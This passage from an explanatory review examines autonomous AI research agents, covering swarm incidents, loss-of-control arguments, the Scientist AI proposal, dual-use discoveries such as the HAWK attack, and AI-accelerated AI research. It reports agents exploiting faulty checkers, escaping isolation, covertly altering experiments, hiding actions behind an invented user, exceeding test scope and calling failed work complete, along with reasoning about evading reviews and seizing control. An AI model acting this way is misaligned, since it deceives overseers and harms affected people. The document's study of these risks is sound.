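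Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models or to estimate how often this happens in practice. They developed the scenario by looking for bad behaviour, and they adjusted it mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A different scenario might have brought out the same behaviour in other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, too small a difference to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

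Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly far more often than any other model in this scenario, and every agent in the DeepMind swarm ran on it. A swarm running a different model might have cheated less, but nobody has reported running the same swarm with other models.

### What separated the useful runs from the harmful ones

The three swarms differed in several ways at once:

| | Purdue | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
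|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make progress in a field, on problems the agents chose | Prove 71 fixed conjectures | Solve 898 fixed cybersecurity tasks |
| Verifier | Fresh agents, Lean for some results, and partial human review | An automatic checker with a flaw | An automatic scoring program |
| Isolation | Little; the agents had full access to the computer | A separate environment for each agent | Separate environments, which the agents got out of |
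| Shared memory | A common collection of notes and papers | A library, a bulletin board and private messages | None intended; the agents created their own |

The quality of the verifier matters, but it does not fully explain the difference, since the Purdue agents also relied on a faulty checking program for a while. But they were told to correct existing results, and an audit could overturn an earlier claim. In the DeepMind swarm, a false solution earned credit immediately and closed the problem to the other agents. The Purdue agents therefore had less to gain from a flaw and were better able to correct it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which ended in a proof checked by Lean, shows that even ten thousand agents can produce something useful when the task has a good verifier.

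Tasks that agents could not solve probably contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Before July, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If the agents discussed *D* tasks in total, the share of each group that came up was

0.93*D*/198 for the unsolved tasks and 0.07*D*/700 for the rest

The first figure is about 47 times the second. This difference does not prove that impossible tasks cause misbehaviour, because an agent that solves its task quickly has little reason to look for help. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked. At Purdue, an agent could drop a problem and choose another. In the shadow evaluations, where Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, an agent whose idea failed could still write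 an honest paper about a negative result.

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do but does not make it behave well. The Purdue agents had full access to the computer and could have done considerable harm, and Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that they gave security less thought than it deserved. They report no incident, but their experiment did not test security. They recommend that others use a dedicated machine and keep agents away from systems that other people depend on. Isolation can fail, however, as it did when OpenAI tried to isolate its agents and they got out.

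Shared memory spreads good ideas as well as bad ones. In Chen and colleagues' work on misbehaving models, agents improved on each other's methods through a shared forum. In the DeepMind swarm, the library spread the false solutions but also let other agents discover them. Removing official channels may not help, because agents sometimes make their own. Clark describes a case from June 2026 in which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to look up information without writing anything online, but left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, which they used to pool answers. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs.

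It is unclear how strongly agents influence one another. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents wrote that they should continue because others were already doing so. But Anderson points out that an agent would probably have found the message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. Its peers may have encouraged the cheating without being the original cause. The agents that changed their minds in the DeepMind swarm are better evidence, because they had at first refused to cheat.

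The wording of the instructions also seems to matter, though not entirely reliably. Most of the DeepMind agents that knew about the flaw did not use it, but there was no comparison run without the warning, so it is unclear whether the warning helped. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested a model on similar tasks with the scaffold and instructions from its public ChatGPT product. The model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed the scaffold and instructions together, so this result does not show how much the instructions contributed.

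### How often such things happen

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own computers for two weeks, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them. The team found at least ten significant security breaches. They acknowledge that a case report like theirs can prove that something is possible, but not how often it occurs. They did not try to estimate a failure rate, because one example is enough to show that a system is vulnerable.

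Another reason the DeepMind result is difficult to turn into a rate is that its 100 agents were not independent trials. One agent found the flaw and the others copied it. If that agent had missed it, the number of cheats might have been zero. The repeated runs suggest that the result was not a fluke, but they involved only one model and one faulty checker.

Small samples can also miss rare behaviour. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, a model that never interfered covertly in 20 runs could still do so up to about 16% of the time, based on a 95% confidence interval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs, the interval is about 34% to 74%. These ranges apply only to the scenario tested.

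OpenAI published figures on a much larger scale in March 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, covering five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. If there were 20 million runs and the monitor never missed a serious case, the true rate of serious cases would very probably be below about one in seven million runs.

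That rate was measured on everyday coding, so it offers little reassurance about the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. The monitor was not running on those tests, which used weaker safeguards and contained many tasks that no model had solved. Even a very low rate can produce serious incidents when a company runs agents on this scale. At one incident per million runs, 20 million runs would produce about 20 incidents.

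METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies. A log would help identify the conditions that lead to incidents, but calculating an incident rate also requires a count of the runs without incidents.

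Studies that count every run in a fixed set are more useful for this purpose. In one such study, Chen and colleagues put cheating at 2.4%. A more common problem is that agents fail without reporting it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test on 97 complete scientific workflows. Part of the test examined ten models running in Claude Code. In 641 of 849 failed runs (76%), the final message still described the work as complete.

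## The argument that long-running goals lead to loss of control

In the DeepMind swarm and the Hugging Face incident, agents broke rules to complete tasks that lasted hours or days. Some researchers expect a more serious problem from capable systems whose goals last for months or years. Such a system would lose a great deal if people stopped it, so it would have a reason to prevent that, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed.

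Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the general case in detail, building on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. For a long-running discovery goal, the argument has four premises:

- People specify the goal imperfectly, because nobody can list every unacceptable way of reaching it.
- A capable system pursues the goal that people specified, even where this differs from what they meant.
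- More resources and fewer interruptions help with almost any goal.
- The longer the goal runs, the more these advantages are worth.

Suppose a laboratory tells a system to find as many new superconductors as it can in a year. More furnaces and computing power would help, but a pause to check the wiring would only take time away from the search. The laboratory obviously wants to prevent fires, but if its instructions mention only the number of superconductors, the system can have a reason to avoid the pause without being hostile to anyone.

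Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system reduces the prevalence of deadly diseases by eliminating all life. Today's language models can easily tell that nobody would mean this. But better understanding alone does not remove the problem, because a system could understand what people meant and still choose its actions by some other standard.

Training can also produce the wrong goal even when people have specified the right one. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play a video game in which it received a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

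### How the incentive grows with length

A simple calculation shows why length might matter. Suppose that each step of a run is worth 1 to the system, and that a review after step 10 has a 20% chance of ending the run. With *N* steps in total, the system expects the review to cost it

0.2 × (*N* − 10)

If a review after step 10 has a 20% chance of ending the run, the expected loss is 0.4 steps for a 12-step task, which has two steps left, and 198 steps for a 1,000-step task, which has 990 left. If avoiding the review takes as much effort as five steps, the system loses fewer steps on average by avoiding it in any run longer than 35 steps.

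| Length of run | Expected loss from the review | Expected loss if each step after the review counts 1% less than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 steps | 18 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 198 | 20 |

The result holds only if the system cares about the total over the whole run. In the right-hand column, even a slight preference for earlier steps cuts the loss on the longest run by about 90%. A system that aimed only to follow its instructions, including the instruction to stop for a review, would lose nothing by stopping. The result also requires that the system know the review is coming and have some way to avoid it.

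A review can also save a run by catching a mistake, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unnoticed mistake has made all the remaining steps worthless, and that a reviewer would find and fix it. Skipping the review then preserves 70% of the remaining value on average, while accepting it preserves 80%. However long the run, a system should accept this review if it aims at correct results, but it doesn't have this reason to accept if it aims only at results that look correct. How well people have specified the goal therefore matters a great deal.

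A longer run also means a larger loss for a system that gets caught, if people end the run whenever they catch an attempt to avoid the review. An attempt with more than a 20% chance of being caught is then never worthwhile, even in a run of a million steps. With a 10% chance and the same five steps of effort, it becomes worthwhile beyond 60 steps. A longer run therefore increases the incentive to avoid the review only for a system that is good enough at evading people.

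The argument depends on the length of the goal an agent holds, which may be much shorter than the project. Researchers could divide a 1,000-step project among separate agents, giving each about 12 steps. If each agent valued only its own task, none would expect to lose more than about 0.4 from a review.

### Reward as a goal

Goals can also come from sources other than the instructions. Bengio and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning might come to pursue its reward, the score it receives in training, as a goal.

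The reward is a number that a program writes into a computer's memory. A system that understood this could overwrite the number and receive the maximum reward at every step without doing any of the work. People would presumably stop the system once they noticed, so it would have to hide its intentions until it could keep them from switching it off. It would also need to secure electricity and spare parts, because there would always be more reward to collect. Bengio and colleagues compare this to training a bear with fish: a cub performs tricks to get them, but a grown bear can take them by force.

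They cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, this kind of tampering is the best way to maximise long-term reward. But the result is about an ideal maximiser, and training may not produce one. The video-game agent from the same paper, for example, passed up the coin and the reward that came with it to do something else that had coincided with reward in training. The result is therefore a strong reason not to build a perfect reward-maximiser, but much weaker evidence about what today's training methods produce.

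### How the premises compare with the evidence

Plenty of evidence shows that people, and AI systems working for them, specify goals badly. In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs, a system with several layers of checks wrote a scoring scale that ranked a new record below the old one.

The evidence that capable systems relentlessly pursue the goal they were given is mixed. Agents in the DeepMind swarm exploited a faulty checker. But the agents in the shadow evaluations underspent their budgets and dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted, which a system determined to get a good review by any means probably would not have done. GPT-6 Astra also stopped exploring its simulated worlds long before its turns ran out, so if anything, it and the shadow-evaluation agents lacked persistence.

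This may not last, because people who want long research projects have a strong reason to train agents to persist, or to instruct them to, as the Purdue researchers did.

Agents have sometimes treated people as obstacles. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 exceeded the intended scope of a security test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute ran the tests without the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano described another case from the institute's testing, in which an agent that came up against a software maintainer hid what it had done and invented another user to vouch for it.

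That agent was working on a bounded test, so this behaviour evidently does not require a long-running goal. There is much less evidence that agents gather resources or influence for use far in the future. The Purdue researchers, whose agents had broad goals, reported no incident, but they were not testing for one.

The premise about how long a goal runs is the least tested part of the argument. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident took more risks the longer they worked, but this could also be because their tasks were still unsolved. A better experiment would give agents the same work and review and vary only how much of the goal remained.

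Even if all four premises hold, a system that tries to avoid interference may fail. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They prefer to identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, and defend against each one. They point out that the agents in recent incidents were bad at hiding their tracks and came to public attention while still far from causing serious harm. They argue that small failures will give people time to react before large ones become possible, but admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

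Bengio and colleagues reply that a system too weak to win a conflict would do better to appear cooperative until it was stronger. This is coherent but hard to test, because good behaviour now would then be no evidence of good behaviour later. The incidents so far fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account better, since the agents broke the rules long before they could get away with it. Future evidence may be harder to interpret. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that AI systems can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

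A system might also behave well nearly all the time and still be dangerous. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) estimates a roughly 90% chance that current models do approximately what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe would exceed 10% even if this remained true of all future systems, because of what they might do on the remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the same discussion, doubted the second claim.

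### How large the risk is now

Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. Christiano thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

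Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By mid-November, his figure for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). The coin-flip estimate can't be compared directly with the earlier 15%, because it assumes that nobody slows down.

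Christiano describes his September figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They carry some weight because he was not always so worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. He changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Those results are evidence that the systems are capable, but they don't show what goals the systems have.

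Christiano worries that training agents to get as much reward as possible could lead them to seek power and hide what they have done, even if no one gives them a long-running goal. If so, assigning shorter tasks would give an agent less to gain from each one but would not remove the tendency.

METR was less alarmed about one company's models. Anthropic's August risk report covered models up to July 2026. According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". METR gave its view in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR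 gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. Based on examples missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

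METR's judgement is compatible with Christiano's warning, which is mostly about models that don't exist yet, because METR's covers models from July. Limited capability is also reassuring only until models become more capable. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for public models, they would have grown about two and a half times between mid-July and early December.

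It is also becoming harder to tell what these systems cannot do. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. But METR's hardest tasks were not hard enough to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Measuring a system's inclinations is even harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for determining whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

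### Scientist AI, a proposal to remove the goals

Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by building Scientist AI, a system designed to understand the world without having goals in it. It has two parts. A world model generates explanations for the available data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine uses these explanations to answer questions, also with probabilities.

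The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. An explanation gains weight if it fits the data well and loses weight if it takes longer to state. In a standard form of this approach, the weight of explanation *T* given data *D* is

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2^(−*L*)

where *L* is the length of the explanation in bits. If two explanations fit equally well and one is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the other's weight. To find the probability of answer *Y* to question *X*, the system averages over all the explanations:

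P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

Averaging across explanations makes the system more cautious than one that uses only the most likely explanation. Suppose one explanation of the data has 70% of the weight and implies that an experiment has a 1% chance of causing harm, while another has 30% and implies a 50% chance. The system would put the risk at 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 50%, or 15.7%, whereas a system that used only the likelier explanation would put it at 1%.

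The Scientist AI would also separate what people write from what is true. If its data include the sentence "this drug is safe", it would treat the sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and separately estimate how likely the drug is to be safe. An ordinary language model learns to predict what people would write, including their mistakes and lies.

Bengio and colleagues think that an AI system needs three properties to pose the danger they describe:

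- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- Affordances are the actions open to the system, such as sending messages or operating machines.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, as when a chess program prefers winning to losing.

The Scientist AI would be intelligent but would not pursue goals, and it would have very few ways to act on the world because it could only report probabilities. It would also carry no memory from one question to the next, which would make it hard to follow a plan. In principle, each question has only one correct probability given the data, so the system would not be free to choose an answer for its effect.

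In practice, training only approximates the correct probabilities, and the errors leave some of that freedom. Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a candidate will win might help the candidate win, and a system could in theory favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if the system did not exist or its answer had no influence.

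The simplest way for a user to restore agency is to ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. A short program could do the same, since this is the loop that turns a language model into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose that a second copy of the system estimate the harm an answer might do, and withhold the answer if the risk is too high. That could stop an ordinary user, but an owner could remove the second copy, and Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures would need the support of laws and treaties.

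Science also requires carrying out experiments. A Scientist AI could recommend the most informative experiment, such as one for which its leading explanations predict different results, but people or robots would have to perform it. If people do, they stay involved and the work goes at their pace. If robots do and return the results automatically, the combined system does have a goal, to learn as much as possible, and more equipment and fewer interruptions would serve that goal too.

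Bengio and colleagues allow a compromise in which a narrow agent operates, for example, the robots in a drug-discovery laboratory, and the Scientist AI checks each action the agent proposes. This is probably the most practical version for experimental science. An agent that knows only about drug discovery is less likely to be good at hacking or persuading people, skills it would need to escape control.

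It is unclear whether developers would choose such a system. The paper argues that commercial and military competition favours more autonomous AI, and agents already solve open problems and run laboratories. A Scientist AI that supervises agents would not have to outperform them, but Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agents it checks, so it would have to improve as they do.

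That has yet to be demonstrated. The 2025 paper acknowledged that researchers had tried the proposed training methods only in specialised fields, with explanations short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. The nonprofit LawZero is now developing the idea. In July 2026, its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical safety case, from a team led by Bengio, for a predictor with no goals of its own. Later that month, NVIDIA donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). A safety case can state exactly which assumptions the design relies on, but only a large working system could show whether they hold and whether the predictor's answers can compete with an agent's.

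An AI system without goals of its own could still help users pursue harmful goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use a Scientist AI to help design biological weapons, which it could do just by answering questions accurately.

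## Discoveries that are dangerous in themselves, and AI research on AI

An AI system can work as designed and still produce something dangerous, such as an accurate answer to a question about weapons. A correct result can also be dangerous when nobody meant any harm. Software that predicts a compound's toxicity helps chemists avoid poisons, but the same predictions would help someone looking for one. Researchers call knowledge or tools dual-use if they can be used for both good and harm.

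Researchers who notice that their work is heading toward a dangerous result can usually decide not to finish it, or not to publish it. In an unattended run, the first person to consider the danger may be whoever reads the final report. By then the result is already in a log or a shared library, or online if the agents have internet access. Better verifiers don't solve this, because a result that has passed a strong check is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

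### A risk framework for scientific agents

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the risks of scientific agents by the user's intent, the scientific domain and the effect on the outside world. A malicious user may ask for something harmful directly, or split it into innocent-looking requests and combine the answers. A well-meaning user may set a harmless goal that leads the agent to a dangerous step, product or by-product. By domain, the risks are chemical, biological, radiological, physical (such as a robot injuring someone) or informational, or come from emerging technology. The agent may harm the natural environment, human health, or society and the economy.

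The distinction between kinds of intent matters most in practice, because each needs a different defence. A filter that refuses malicious requests does nothing about an honest request that has a dangerous answer. Tang and colleagues complain that the existing safety benchmarks for science tested only whether a model refused malicious requests. They propose three groups of safeguards:

- **Human regulation.** Users would need training and a licence, and auditors would review logs of their sessions. A committee like those that approve clinical studies would assess proposals in advance, and an independent board would check developers' work.
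- **Agent alignment.** Developers would include scientific hazards in the examples they use to train models, and testers would try to provoke agents into harmful behaviour.
- **Agent regulation and environmental feedback.** Agents would practise in simulated laboratories, where mistakes hurt nobody. A second "critic" model would look for hazards in their plans, and human experts might have to approve each use of the most dangerous tools.

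Licensing would be hard to enforce now that anyone can turn a general-purpose model into a scientific agent by adding a scaffold. The Purdue swarms ran on one computer, with subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Session logs would help catch a user who splits a harmful request into pieces, but not one who spreads the pieces across several companies' models.

Requiring experts to approve experiments conflicts with running a system unattended. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots carried out 36,000 reactions in six months. Checking each one for five minutes would have taken 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. Tang and colleagues would require approval only for critical tools. That would take far less time, but somebody would have to know in advance which tools and experiments are critical.

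Developers have since built some of these safeguards into working systems. A person checks Eve's experimental plans for safety, and a supervisor can veto unsafe actions by the optical system AHOIS. OpenAI's monitoring software does some of what a critic would do. The people who run each system control all these checks, whereas Tang and colleagues also wanted outside review.

Testing has moved more slowly towards what they asked for. Researchers did try to provoke harmful behaviour in *Agents of Chaos*, but the agents had email accounts and computers, not laboratory equipment. Neither gate in Autonomous Science Bench concerns safety.

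### Giving information and carrying out experiments

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that debates about AI and biological weapons often confuse providing information with being able to carry out experiments. According to the paper, agents are increasingly good at planning over long periods, coordinating structured work and operating robots or software, but they still struggle with manual skills learned by practice, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. The A-Lab has the same difficulty in a harmless setting, where it alerts a graduate student when a rack jams.

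If this is right, agents help some would-be attackers more than others. A person alone with a chatbot still lacks the practical skills, while a group that can pay for an automated laboratory can use agents for the tasks they do best. The paper's main near-term concerns are therefore well-funded non-state groups and some attacks on agriculture. It recommends better screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, better surveillance for biological threats, and more investment in AI-assisted defence.

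Screening works the same way whether a person or an agent places the order. It would also catch some dangerous orders from well-meaning users, which a filter for malicious requests would miss.

Knowing how to do something dangerous is different from being able to do it, but that difference is only temporarily reassuring. Companies build automated laboratories to replace manual skill, and agents may get better at troubleshooting. A group that already has the skills and equipment may also lack only the information. For now, the owners of automated laboratories can check what their customers order, which is a good reason to regulate at that stage.

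### HAWK

In cryptography, the gap between information and execution is much smaller, because a computer can often carry out an attack as soon as someone has worked it out. A recent example involves HAWK, a method of producing digital signatures, which show that a message or software update really comes from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

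Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, which relies on the difficulty of a lattice problem. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not settled whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude found such a symmetry. One agent had dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

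For a small version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps per second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of about 585 years. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher working with Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised it on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

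Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July, at the same time as a notice on the competition's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Disclosure was easy for several reasons that had little to do with AI. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental, and nobody was relying on it. The competition exists partly so that experts can break weak candidates before anyone uses them. The designers were a small, known group, and anyone could check the attack by running it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post from the day after the announcement, adds that the model was still unreleased, which probably made it less likely that somebody else would find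 the same attack between June and July.

A flaw in a widely used system would be much harder to handle. Companies, governments and device makers would have to replace the system, which could take years. Publishing the details would help attackers in the meantime, but keeping them secret would leave users exposed to anyone else who found the flaw, perhaps with another $100,000 of model calls. If the flaw were in encryption, replacing the system would not protect messages attackers had already recorded.

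It might also take some time to find out whether the flaw was real. In a second project, Claude improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that was weakened to seven of its ten rounds of scrambling. The attack has no practical use. Claude found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. If the claimed attack had been on the full cipher, they would have had to decide whether to warn people before knowing if the flaw was real.

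Anthropic says that researchers need to decide, with input from academia, government and industry, how to respond if a model finds a flaw with immediate consequences. Claude has also produced a result somewhat closer to such a case, a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher that is part of an international standard. The full cipher is unaffected, and Anthropic announced the result without publishing the method.

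In the AES project, a person chose the target and had to insist on it. Claude at first reported that there was nothing easy to find, and later proposed switching to another cipher. The researcher told it to keep looking for something worth publishing. If a system chooses its own targets, it may search for a flaw without anyone having decided that it should.

The HAWK agents worked in a sandbox while a person followed their progress. Agents with internet access might reveal a flaw before anyone had verified it or warned the people affected. For example, they might post their notes on a public website, as the agents on the German wiki posted their answers.

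### When AI research speeds up AI research

Research on AI is a special case because a discovery can improve the system that made it, or that system's successor. Kirgis and colleagues list several small examples. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps versions based on their scores on programming tests. AIDE2 improves the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments. At the leading AI companies, the process is larger and includes people, who use current models to help develop the next ones.

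METR tried to measure the effect at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

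METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

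The figure of 1.9 depends on the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. This figure may be lower because Anthropic's index understated the company's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, also report METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work.

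How much this matters depends on whether the acceleration compounds. At a steady two times the old pace, ten years' worth of progress takes five years. Suppose instead that the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The next two years' worth takes one year, the two after that take six months, then three months, and so on. The total time stays under two years, no matter how much progress is made. No real process could continue like this, because experiments take time and computing power is limited, but it matters how soon such limits slow it down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

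On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. The company said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the announcement, Anthropic said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about that. The two statements are compatible because the announcement was about where the research is heading, not about a single model.

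In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

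The redactions may protect Anthropic's business, but there is also a safety argument for them, because a more efficient way to train models helps careless developers as much as careful ones. Publishing the HAWK result let other people check it and act on it. Publishing the evidence on AI research could also speed up the process that people are worried about, but withholding it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgment.

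The problems with unattended runs are also more serious when AI systems do research on AI. If an agent makes a mistake in an experiment on training methods, or covertly changes the experiment, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in simulations, the effects could carry over into the next model. Automated research can also make models safer. Anthropic's agents, for example, found ways to reduce deception and sycophancy in small models.

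### Whether open-ended research will remain the bottleneck

Sceptics reply that speeding up part of the research process has limited value if the rest still depends on people. Thomas Kwa makes this argument about programming in an opinion post, where he notes that others at METR disagree. If the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding can raise output only so far. One reader calculates in the comments that output could at most double if the other work used to take half the time. In another comment, a reader reports that faster coding lets people test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before.

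The same reasoning applies to research as a whole. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI makes that share 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

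In the shadow evaluations, the agents handled the engineering but made little progress on the research questions, which suggests that those questions might be the slow part. Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of explosive progress assume that researchers will hand whole projects to agents. They also note that companies have provided little documentation for some of their claims. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but the 81-page document it published about the model does not mention this.

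METR's findings partly support the sceptics. Chan and Huamani report that METR thinks AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But METR still estimated that progress had roughly doubled, so a company can speed up substantially without agents that can run whole projects, with people supplying the judgment and agents doing more of the other work.

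The ceiling also rises if agents take over more of the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that more autonomous contributions could come soon. If human judgment remains a fixed bottleneck, Anthropic's progress should stop accelerating once the other work takes almost no time, but it should keep accelerating if agents learn to exercise that judgment themselves. METR's estimate is not yet enough to tell which will happen, because it covers only about a year of faster progress and relies on well-specified tasks, which require the least judgment about what to study.

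## The case for letting systems run, and what supervision can still do

If human judgment is the slowest part of research, each human approval delays the work. Advocates of long unattended runs argue that these delays are now large, and that machines can do much of the checking that human approval is supposed to provide.

### The argument from speed

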